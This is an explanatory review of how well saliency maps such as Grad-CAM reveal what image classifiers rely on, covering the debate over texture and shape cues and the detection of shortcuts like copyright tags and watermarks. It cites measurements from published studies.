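HiResCAM doesn't make the grid finer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured the grid's effect on 859 brain scans with tumours. Their classifier was 97.9% accurate, but its last activation maps were only 8 by 8. They counted how often each map's highest point fell inside the tumour. They also tested their own method, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the gradients and adds a 30 by 30 grid from an earlier layer.

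| Tumour type | Average size in cells (8 by 8) | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 2.47 | 9.4% | 12.2% | 23.6% |
| Meningioma | 2.98 | 46.9% | 55.7% | 75.1% |
| Pituitary | 0.90 | 1.3% | 5.7% | 27.7% |

(The classifier ends in global average pooling, but they took the maps from before its last activation function, so the gradients still varied between positions.)

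An enlarged map has its peak at the centre of a cell, and a tumour smaller than a cell can lie between two centres. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target must cover about four cells, two in each direction, for the peak to fall reliably inside it. Without the finer grid, their method found only 7.3% of the pituitary tumours, so most of its advantage on these tumours came from the grid.

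Cell size doesn't explain everything, since gliomas and meningiomas cover similar numbers of cells. Gliomas have blurred edges, and the classifier may have relied on swelling around the tumour. In that case a faithful map would peak outside it and fail the test.

Jalwana and colleagues get a finer grid from the last layer itself by running the network on enlarged copies of the photograph, up to about 1,000 pixels wide. They discard copies that change the label and average the rest. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to recover the detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map. They observed that the coarse map marks the cat but doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat", while the combined map shows the stripes. But Guided Backprop also produces crisp edges for networks with random weights, so the appearance of stripes in the combined map is poor evidence that the network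 used them.

### What the explanation gap measures here

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the largest explanation gap of the methods that Mehrpanah and colleagues tested, at 0.130. Guided Backprop was next, at 0.031, and SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017.

Grad-CAM's gap mainly reflects the coarseness of the grid and doesn't mean that the method marked the wrong places. At the last layer of ResNet-50, HiResCAM would produce the same map and so have the same gap, even though each cell shows its exact contribution to the score. The ranking also depends on the network. On a small convolutional network, SmoothGrad's gap was slightly larger than Grad-CAM's, at 0.104 against 0.097.

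### The case for broader regions

Grad-CAM's broader regions are sometimes what people want, for example when cutting cats out of photographs. In Draelos and Carin's tests on photographs, its maps overlapped more with the outlines of the objects than HiResCAM's did (31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet-34 variant). They also asked crowd workers to compare 250 pairs of maps. For cats, 49% of the answers rated the Grad-CAM map as more focused on the animal, and 25% the HiResCAM map. But Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never be used to judge an explanation, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks.

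A better argument for averaging applies to networks that the proof doesn't cover. Jalwana and colleagues note that gradients can change sharply after a small change in the activations, so multiplying by them directly can exaggerate a position's importance. Averaging makes the gradients more stable, much as SmoothGrad does for larger changes to the input. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM against such changes by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and recording how the score changed. Grad-CAM's maps had a weak rank correlation with the results, at 0.254, but a higher one than Guided Backprop's, at 0.168.

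Some questions also concern only regions of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Without needing to know which details of the hair had mattered, they added female doctors and male nurses, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

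Another of their results less clearly supports the method. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for people to notice, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM's map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat, which they took as a sign of robustness, but the network now gave that label almost no probability. Because the map is rescaled to its own maximum, it shows where the evidence for a label lies but not how strong it is. It also doesn't reveal the alteration that changed the prediction.

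### How medical researchers check the maps

Grad-CAM is still the usual explanation method in medical imaging. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, reviewed 61 studies and found that Grad-CAM made up 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 of 127 studies used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. Many studies include no explanations. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanations in only 40 of 213 studies.

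Researchers often check the maps only by looking at them. Of the 61 dental studies, 27 evaluated their explanations only qualitatively, and another 12 relied on expert review. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, reviewed 32 studies and found that few measured the quality of the maps. They warn that coarse maps can obscure small lesions even when the network has processed the whole scan. An expert who notices that a map misses a lesion still can't tell whether the network used detail that the map can't show.

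Overlap with a lesion doesn't show that a map is faithful to the model either. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) examines a brain tumour classifier trained to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when the scan is transformed. Compared with ordinary training, this improved the insertion score from 0.73 to 0.78 but worsened the deletion score from 0.36 to 0.41, while the score on a third faithfulness test stayed at 0.57. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues had a similar result. Their method found tumours more than twice as often as Grad-CAM, but its deletion score was worse, at 0.510 against 0.465. LayerCAM, a related method, came second at finding tumours, yet its maps still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals after the final classifier was scrambled. The correlation fell to 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM.

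HiResCAM maps still need such checks. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* cautions that its maps don't always mark the diagnostically relevant region and can differ a lot between networks trained on the same task. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) similarly warns that Grad-CAM may highlight the background or imaging artifacts, that its faithfulness can vary between datasets and tasks, and that users have to choose the layer carefully. Randomization, insertion and deletion tests can help catch a map that marks the wrong organ. They are much less useful for tissue texture finer than a grid cell, because the map gives neighbouring pixels nearly the same score whether or not the network relied on the differences between them.

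## Texture cues in image classifiers

A texture cue is repeated fine surface detail, such as that of fur or tissue, that helps identify an object apart from its outline. An explanation map that can't show this detail leaves out something important only if classifiers use it. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about how much image classifiers rely on texture cues, and their answers depend heavily on how they test it.

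### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed ResNet-50 a close-up of elephant skin, which it labelled "Indian elephant" with a probability of 81.4%, and a photograph of a cat, which it labelled "tabby cat" with 71.1%. They combined the two into a picture with the shape of the cat and the skin of the elephant. People still see a cat, but the network gave "Indian elephant" 63.9% and split nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan.

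They made such pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a network's internal responses match the content of one picture and the texture statistics of another. Their sources were 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, from 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. They used only sources that four networks all recognised correctly, so that a wrong answer later couldn't be due to a bad source. They made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. The two categories were the same in 80 of these, so shape and texture conflicted in the other 1,200.

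Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. These are the results for people and networks, counting only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

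The preference for texture came more from the training data than from the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs had the right label among its top five predictions for only 16.4% of the repainted pictures, compared with 92.9% of normal photographs.

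In one control experiment, they cut textures out in the shape of an object instead of using style transfer, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. They considered these images harder to interpret, but the difference suggests that some of the preference depended on how they made the images.

### Networks that see only small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed that a classifier can do well from small patches alone. They altered ResNet-50 so that each unit in its last layer receives information from only a small square of the photograph. The network scores each square separately and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the squares doesn't affect the result. The right label was among the network's top five 87.6% of the time with squares of 33 by 33 pixels, and 80.5% of the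 time with squares of 17 by 17 pixels. The latter is about the same as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012.

Ordinary networks also rely somewhat on local texture. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps local texture but destroys overall shape, and VGG-16's top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. But the algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, and Brendel and Bethge found more interaction between distant parts of the image in deeper networks.

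These results are evidence for local cues, which aren't always textures. A square of 33 by 33 pixels can contain an eye or the tip of an ear. The patch-based networks often recognised animals by their eyes or legs, and the tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's hands, by the fingers around it. The experiments therefore couldn't distinguish a network that uses fur from one that uses the shapes of small parts.

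### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made this distinction the centre of their case against Geirhos and colleagues. They found three faults in the cue-conflict experiment:

- Style transfer copies more than texture. A picture of a boat with the "texture" of a chair also contains the chair's colours and pieces of its outline.
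- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so there is more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

They also objected to the forced choice, because a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without needing that cue in a normal photograph. They instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the whole object, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. This smooths a cat's fur but mostly preserves the edge between the cat and the sofa.

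The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered photographs, for twenty people and for ResNet-50 with two training recipes:

| Cue removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape (3 by 3 shuffle) | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 |
| Local shape (6 by 6 shuffle) | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 |
| Texture (bilateral filter) | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 |
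| Colour (greyscale) | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The case rests on the second row, because the network with basic training lost slightly more accuracy without texture than without global shape.

One reason to be careful with that row is that shuffling leaves visible lines where the squares meet, and the lines themselves may cause a network to make errors. To check this, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from a shuffled picture over the original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone brought the basic ResNet-50 down to 0.54, while the full shuffle brought it down to 0.07. The lines also interrupt some shapes, so not all of the drop they cause is an artifact.

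The other reason is that the shuffle removed more shape than the filter removed texture. On the team's scales, where an unaltered photograph scores 1, a nearly identical bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18. Networks may have kept more accuracy after filtering partly because about half of the texture remained.

### Other labels and other kinds of image

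How much a classifier relies on texture or local shape also varies between labels. Across all 1,000 ImageNet labels, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The shuffle reduced accuracy more than the filter did for 88% of the labels. Predictably, the exceptions included zebras, corn and spiders' webs, which depended unusually little on local shape, and the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a dog with a wavy coat, which depended unusually heavily on texture.

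Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image. Networks for medical images depended more on colour than networks for everyday photographs, although the five medical datasets differed a lot. Filtering out texture hurt performance moderately for blood cells and tissue slides and only a little for skin lesions and retinas. Networks for satellite and aerial images relied on texture the most, probably because many of their labels, such as farmland or housing, describe a repeated pattern more than an object with an outline.

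### Matching the damage

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with comparing shuffled and filtered images. If shuffling lowers a network's accuracy more than filtering does, the network may rely more on shape, or shuffling may have destroyed more of what distinguishes a cat from a dog. We can't use shape and texture scores to determine which, because moving a photograph five pixels to the side sharply lowers its shape score even though the cat is as recognisable as before.

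Their Semantic Degradation Index measures how far an operation mixes up the categories. It describes each photograph by a long list of numbers and treats the list as a point in space. If the categories are easy to tell apart, cats lie close to other cats and far from dogs. With $S_B$ as the spread between the centres of the categories and $S_W$ as the spread within them, separability is

$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

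and the index is the share of separability that an operation destroys:

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If a blur lowers $J$ from 4 to 3, its index is 0.25. A distortion that also lowers $J$ to 3 counts as equally damaging, so we can compare how the two affect a network's accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues removed texture with a Gaussian blur, and shape with a distortion that bends the photograph smoothly without adding lines. They varied the strength of each and compared the two where their indices overlapped. All five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under the blur than under the distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

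The reversal must be partly due to the choice of operations, not just to matching the damage. Before any matching, with each operation at one fixed setting, ResNet-50 kept less accuracy under the blur (64.1%) than under the distortion (72.3%). The same was true of three of the other four networks, with EfficientNet the exception. Gaussian blur also softens outlines, and the blurred photographs reached only 0.567 on one of the two shape scores, where 1 means no change. Some of the accuracy lost under the blur may therefore be due to lost shape.

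The index also depends on the list of numbers that describes each photograph. Jiang and colleagues designed this list by hand from wavelets, which measure how strongly an image varies at a given place and scale, and it may not reflect what makes a cat recognisable. Because the list records wavelet values position by position, bending a photograph may change the list a great deal while the cat stays easy to recognise. The index would then overstate the damage from bending and pair mild distortions with strong blurs, making texture look more important than it is. If the list instead exaggerates the loss of fine detail, texture would look less important than it is. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on these wavelet features and on the operations, networks and photographs they used.

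### Preferring a cue and being able to use it

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network's preference between conflicting cues is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well the network uses either one. Suppose one network recognises the shape in 8% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 2%, and another recognises them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape preference of 0.8, though the second recognises each cue ten times as often.

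The cue-conflict test can make a damaged network seem to classify images more like a person does. When Kim, Lee and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, the networks became less accurate and less sensitive to both shape and texture, but their preference for shape in the test increased.

Restricting the possible answers also distorts the results. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that doesn't offer "rabbit" records "cat". With the full set of labels, convolutional networks' answers matched the shape in only 4% of the conflict pictures on average and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% with restricted labels. So the networks' answers usually matched neither cue, and the well-known percentages describe only the minority of pictures in which they matched one.

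Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore made 6,000 pictures, each showing either a pure shape or a pure texture. The shapes come from ten categories that people know by their form, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the textures from ten that people know by their surface, such as strawberries and brain coral. Sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking. If the correct label comes first, second and fourth for three pictures, the sensitivity is $(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14)/3$, or 0.58. By this measure, texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's total sensitivity, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the older pictures.

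An even balance on these pictures shows that ResNet-50 can use either kind of cue when the other is missing and the category suits it. We can't infer from this what the network uses to recognise a cat, which has both a distinctive outline and distinctive fur. Burgert and Jiang and their colleagues instead asked how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is weakened and the rest of the photograph stays.

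Researchers still use the older tests. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses a cue-conflict test and reports that standard vision networks rely mostly on texture and that training with language shifts them towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses both cue conflict and shuffled patches.

### The same patch for fur and for outline

Suppose a smoothed map of the tabby photograph highlights the cat's head and shoulders. The map shows where the evidence was, but most people will assume that the network recognised the cat's face, because they would have done so themselves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as the difference between the "where" and the "what", and warns that people are left to guess the "what". *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird species,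 whose maps usually mark the head or upper body and look almost identical. We can't tell from them whether the label depended on colour, texture or the shape of a part.

Deleting pixels, as the usual faithfulness scores do, doesn't help, because the fur and the contours of the head lie in the same pixels. Four imaginary networks make this clear. Each cue counts as 1 if it is present in the patch and 0 if it isn't:

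| Score | Photograph intact | Patch deleted | Only fur removed | Only outline removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \cdot \text{outline}$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $3 \cdot \text{fur}$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $3 \cdot \max(\text{outline}, \text{fur})$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $3 \cdot \text{outline} \cdot \text{fur}$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect deletion test gives all four networks the same result, and a smoothed map could correctly mark the same patch for each. We need both of the last two columns to tell the networks apart. Removing only the fur would not distinguish the first network from the third, which can use either cue, or the second from the fourth, which needs both.

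### Maps that separate scales

Some methods try to show scale in the map as well as location. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) takes the gradient with respect to wavelet values instead of pixels, so each place in the photograph gets a separate score for each scale. An earlier wavelet method, in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023), separates the fur inside an animal's ear, which appears at a scale of one to two pixels, from the shape of the ear, which appears at two to four.

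The simplest wavelet describes two neighbouring pixels by their average and their difference, or more exactly by $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$. The first is the coarse part and the second the fine part. Take the earlier example in which the cat's fur gives the gradient a pattern of +1 and −1 on alternate pixels:

| Map of the two pixels | Coarse score | Fine score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 1.41 |
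| Blurred, $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Signs dropped, $(1, 1)$ | 1.41 | 0 |

The raw gradient correctly attributes the whole effect to fine detail. Blurring the gradient map removes this effect, and dropping the signs moves it to the coarse scale, where it looks like evidence from a broad region. The scales therefore have to be separated before blurring the map or dropping its signs. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image preserves the fine-scale pattern, and Kasmi and colleagues use this averaging in one version of their method.

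Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than ResNets trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the image. This doesn't establish that it relied more on texture, because sharp outlines also contain fine detail. The method can show that the network responds to detail one or two pixels wide, but not whether that detail is fur or the edge of an ear.

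*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that searches for the smallest part of a photograph that preserves the network's classification. Earlier methods chose which pixels to keep and forced the selection to be smooth, because otherwise the search can arrange the remaining pixels into shapes that were never in the photograph. In one example, it produced an artificial barn that the network recognised. But a smooth selection keeps everything in a region, including patterns the network doesn't use.

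Instead of pixels, Kolek and colleagues select shearlets, which are short, elongated wave patterns, each with its own position, scale and direction. They prove that removing shearlets from an idealized continuous image can't create a new edge. In tests on 500 photographs, their selections preserved the classifier's answer with less of the image than smooth selections did, and added few false edges. Smoothing is therefore one way to prevent false edges, but selecting shearlets mostly prevents them while keeping fine detail. However, a selection shows only what is enough for the label, so one containing just the outline wouldn't distinguish the first network in the table from the third.

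### Testing one photograph

We could test what ResNet-50 used in the tabby photograph by filtering the fur inside the marked patch while keeping the contours sharp, then bending the contours in another copy while leaving the fur as it is. Each change needs a control, such as applying the same filter to the sofa, in case the network is reacting to the filtering itself. A useful third test would replace the fur with another animal's coat, which avoids showing the network a furless cat. We would record both the score and the label, and repeat the tests at several strengths, because the dispute between Burgert et al. and Jiang et al. shows how much the results can depend on strength.

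The dispute is mostly about which cue matters more, and we don't need to settle that to judge a smoothed map. In both studies, weakening texture reduced the accuracy of every convolutional network. For ResNet-50 with basic training, the loss was about 20% with the bilateral filter, and Jiang and colleagues measured a loss of about 36% with a blur. We therefore can't assume that fine detail in a map is noise. We can't assume it is texture either, because the studies altered photographs, and a speckle in the gradient need not correspond to any visible pattern in the photograph.

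The outcome of the dispute matters even less for Grad-CAM. The squares in the 6 by 6 shuffle are about 37 pixels wide, and each cell in Grad-CAM's map of a ResNet-50 is 32 pixels wide. So if Burgert and colleagues are right that local shape matters most, much of that shape is also too small for the map to show.

These losses are averages over many photographs, so we can't use them to determine whether the fur mattered for this particular tabby, but they help us decide which classifiers to check first. A blurred map is more likely to hide the deciding cue in a classifier of farmland and housing than in one that identifies clocks.

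## Shortcuts that a smoothed map can miss

Classifiers can also learn cues that, unlike a cat's fur, have nothing to do with the object, and people who audit classifiers often use maps to look for these cues. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to test. Relying on one is also called the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was relying on his questioners' facial expressions, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

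### The photographer's tag

The best-known shortcut in image classification also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a photograph statistically. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, the two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

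Layer-wise relevance propagation explains a prediction by dividing the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until every pixel has a share. The network's map marked the horse and rider, but the older classifier's map marked the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

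They then tested the classifiers directly. Without the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's decision hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The map that exposed the tag was coarse, because the method spread each patch's score evenly over the patch's pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a procedure called SpRAy, which shrinks the maps further and then groups similar ones. The tag still showed up clearly. SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that made each photograph square. This padding was mostly plain blue in the aeroplane photographs. The full-size maps already contained evidence of this shortcut, but people who looked through them for all 20 categories had not noticed it.

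### How much of a cue survives a blur

A tag is large and all in one place. To see what happens to other cues, suppose a map gives a score of 0.05 to each of the 10,000 pixels that show a cat. We add a cue elsewhere in the photograph and blur the map with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 5 pixels. The inside of the cat stays at 0.05. A single pixel with a score of 1 spreads out into a faint spot with a peak of

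$$\frac{1}{2\pi \cdot 5^2} \approx 0.0064$$

The pixel had 20 times the cat's value before the blur and has about an eighth of it afterwards. The same calculation for other cues gives:

| Cue | Score before | Highest value after | Multiple of the cat's value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 0.0064 | 0.13 |
| Square of 3 by 3 pixels | 1 | 0.056 | 1.1 |
| Square of 5 by 5 pixels | 1 | 0.147 | 2.9 |
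| Tag of 40 by 40 pixels | 1 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Columns of +1 and −1 across the image | ±1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Even score across the image | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The large tag is unaffected, and the 5 by 5 square is still brighter than the cat. The 3 by 3 square is about as bright as the cat and would be easy to overlook.

The even score also remains after the blur, but it has no edges and looks like a pale background. Its total over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph is about 502, slightly more than the cat's 500.

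If the scores are contributions to the output, the blurred map is right to make the cat more prominent than the single pixel, because the cat adds 500 and the pixel adds 1. A pixel that contributed as much as the whole cat would still have a peak of 3.2 after the blur, 64 times the cat's value. We can't reason this way about a raw gradient, because its scores are slopes, and a pixel's effect also depends on how much the pixel changes. A marker may change a pixel from black to white, while the cat's pixels differ only slightly from those of a dog.

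Blurring removes the alternating columns no matter how strong they are, so the blurred map would not show their effect on the classifier's score. If a raw gradient contains them, adding the same pattern to the photograph at a strength of only 0.01 would raise the score by about 502, assuming the gradient stays constant over that distance.

Some measures of noise would also count a tiny shortcut as noise. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* warns that measures based on image compression can't separate random fluctuations from legitimate fine detail. One of its preferred alternatives uses a filter that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels. But the filter also responds strongly to a lone bright pixel, so choosing maps by this measure would tend to favour those that had lost the pixel.

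### When people don't know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one category of the training images. They then added the shortcut to images that a model had assigned to other categories, and counted the model as relying on it if more than 85% of these predictions switched to the shortcut's category.

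They then measured the structural similarity between each model's maps and an ideal map that marked only the shortcut:

| Shortcut and task | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, hands | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Tag, knees | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Tag, dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Blurred background, hands | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Blurred background, knees | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Blurred background, dogs | 0.29 | 0.30 |

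The raw gradient and SmoothGrad both did reasonably well with the tag and badly with the blurred background. Smoothing can't be the reason for the failure, since the raw gradient failed too. But SmoothGrad isn't a spatial blur, so we can't tell from these results what effect a spatial blur would have had.

The maps also gave false positives. When a dog photograph contained the tag, the raw gradient's similarity to the ideal map was 0.76 for a model that had not learned to rely on the tag and 0.71 for the model that had.

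In a separate study, 200 people looked at a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. For a classifier that relied on one, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell below 3 only in the group that had been warned and saw scores for how sensitive the classifier was to named concepts. Nobody saw raw gradients, so we can't tell whether smoothing made the shortcuts harder to spot. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown.

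Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied false alarms more closely in *Feature salience*. They trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first group's training images, on half of each in the second's, and on none in the third's. Only the first group could use the watermark as a shortcut, and its performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5 is chance) on test images where the watermark no longer predicted the label.

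Yet five explanation methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups. At least 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area was explained by whether the test image contained the watermark, and at most 3% by whether the watermark had predicted the label in training. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Some of this highlighting may be accurate. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when one appeared, so the watermark affected their output. But a bright tag in a map isn't enough to show that a classifier learned a shortcut. In the horse example, the convincing evidence came from removing the tag and adding it to the car.

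### Networks with hand-set weights

A network may not learn a planted shortcut as intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the label depended on objects at both the centre and the edge of an image, but a network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. A map that correctly ignored the centre would look wrong to anyone who judged it by the design of the data.

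Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of a network by hand, so they knew exactly what it computed. It counts the pixels of several chosen colours and reports which colour is most common. To detect a colour with red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$, it computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. Three matches give 1, and two or fewer give 0. Every pixel of a chosen colour counts equally, and pixels of the other chosen colours count against it. A correct map would therefore consist of flat patches.

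Each map's score combined precision, the share of the map's total that falls on relevant pixels, with recall, how strongly the map marks those pixels. A method had to reach a combined score of 0.5 to pass. Grad-CAM and two other methods with smooth maps passed, but only for pixels that count in favour of a colour. Grad-CAM had high recall, but enlarging its coarse grid blurred the map and lowered its precision.

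Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a smoothed version of the correct answer, to be fair to them. This is reasonable for testing whether a map marks the right region, but it makes the test less sensitive to lost detail. If the only relevant pixel were in a corner, the blur from the earlier example would leave 0.64% of a perfect map's total on that pixel. Blurring the correct answer too would hide most of this loss.

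LIME, which scores whole regions of an image, passed when the regions matched the coloured objects well but failed when the image was divided differently. So averaging over a region does little damage if the network treats the whole region alike.

DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, identified the relevant pixels but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This speckle is an error of the method, because the network counts those pixels equally. Blurring the map might not correct it, because if the positive and negative values were balanced, they would cancel out and the whole object would vanish from the map.

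Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the usual tests of faithfulness. They made it respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might respond to unfamiliar images. The insertion test's ranking of explanation methods then had a rank correlation of 0.02 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.42 without the unpredictable responses. For the deletion test, the correlation was 0.47 with them and 0.61 without. A network that counts colours is very different from a trained ResNet-50, but the result is another reason to doubt the gains in insertion scores from filtering.

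### Planted shortcuts in medical scans

Medical images can contain shortcuts that doctors can't see. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise which slices of breast MRI scans contained a tumour. In one experiment, all the training slices with tumours came from scanners with a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla, and all those without tumours came from 3-tesla scanners. Won and colleagues say that people can't distinguish the two kinds of scan by eye. ResNet-50 was 99% accurate on validation images with the same pattern but only 52% accurate on a test set without it. Networks trained on random selections of patients were 77% to 82% accurate on similar tests.

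A stronger field gives sharper images with less noise, so the cue may lie in fine detail across the whole scan. Blurring a map would then remove some of the evidence. An unblurred map might not help much either, because people expect to see speckle everywhere in one. Won and colleagues didn't test any maps.

In another experiment, the slices with tumours were all the same way up and the others were upside down. Accuracy fell from 100% to 52%. Flipping a scan moves the tissue without changing it, so no particular pixel contains the cue. A map of a classifier that uses this cue might mark breast tissue, as we would hope to see with a sound classifier.

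Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for coarse maps in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, using data in which 99.5% of the patients with fluid were women and 99.5% of those without it were men. They trained a second network to predict sex, and a third to detect fluid from balanced data. For each network, they divided the Grad-CAM maps into square blocks, ranked the blocks by importance in each image and took each block's median rank over the test set.

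They then measured how closely the first network's ranking matched the sex classifier's, after accounting for what both shared with the balanced network. For ResNet-50, this partial correlation was 0.91, and it fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. In a similar experiment with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. So even very coarse maps contained evidence of a shortcut that people can't easily see.

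The method averages over blocks by design, because pixel-level maps vary too much from one training run to the next. Using blocks of 8 by 8 pixels instead of 16 by 16 made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because both are smaller than the cells of ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps.

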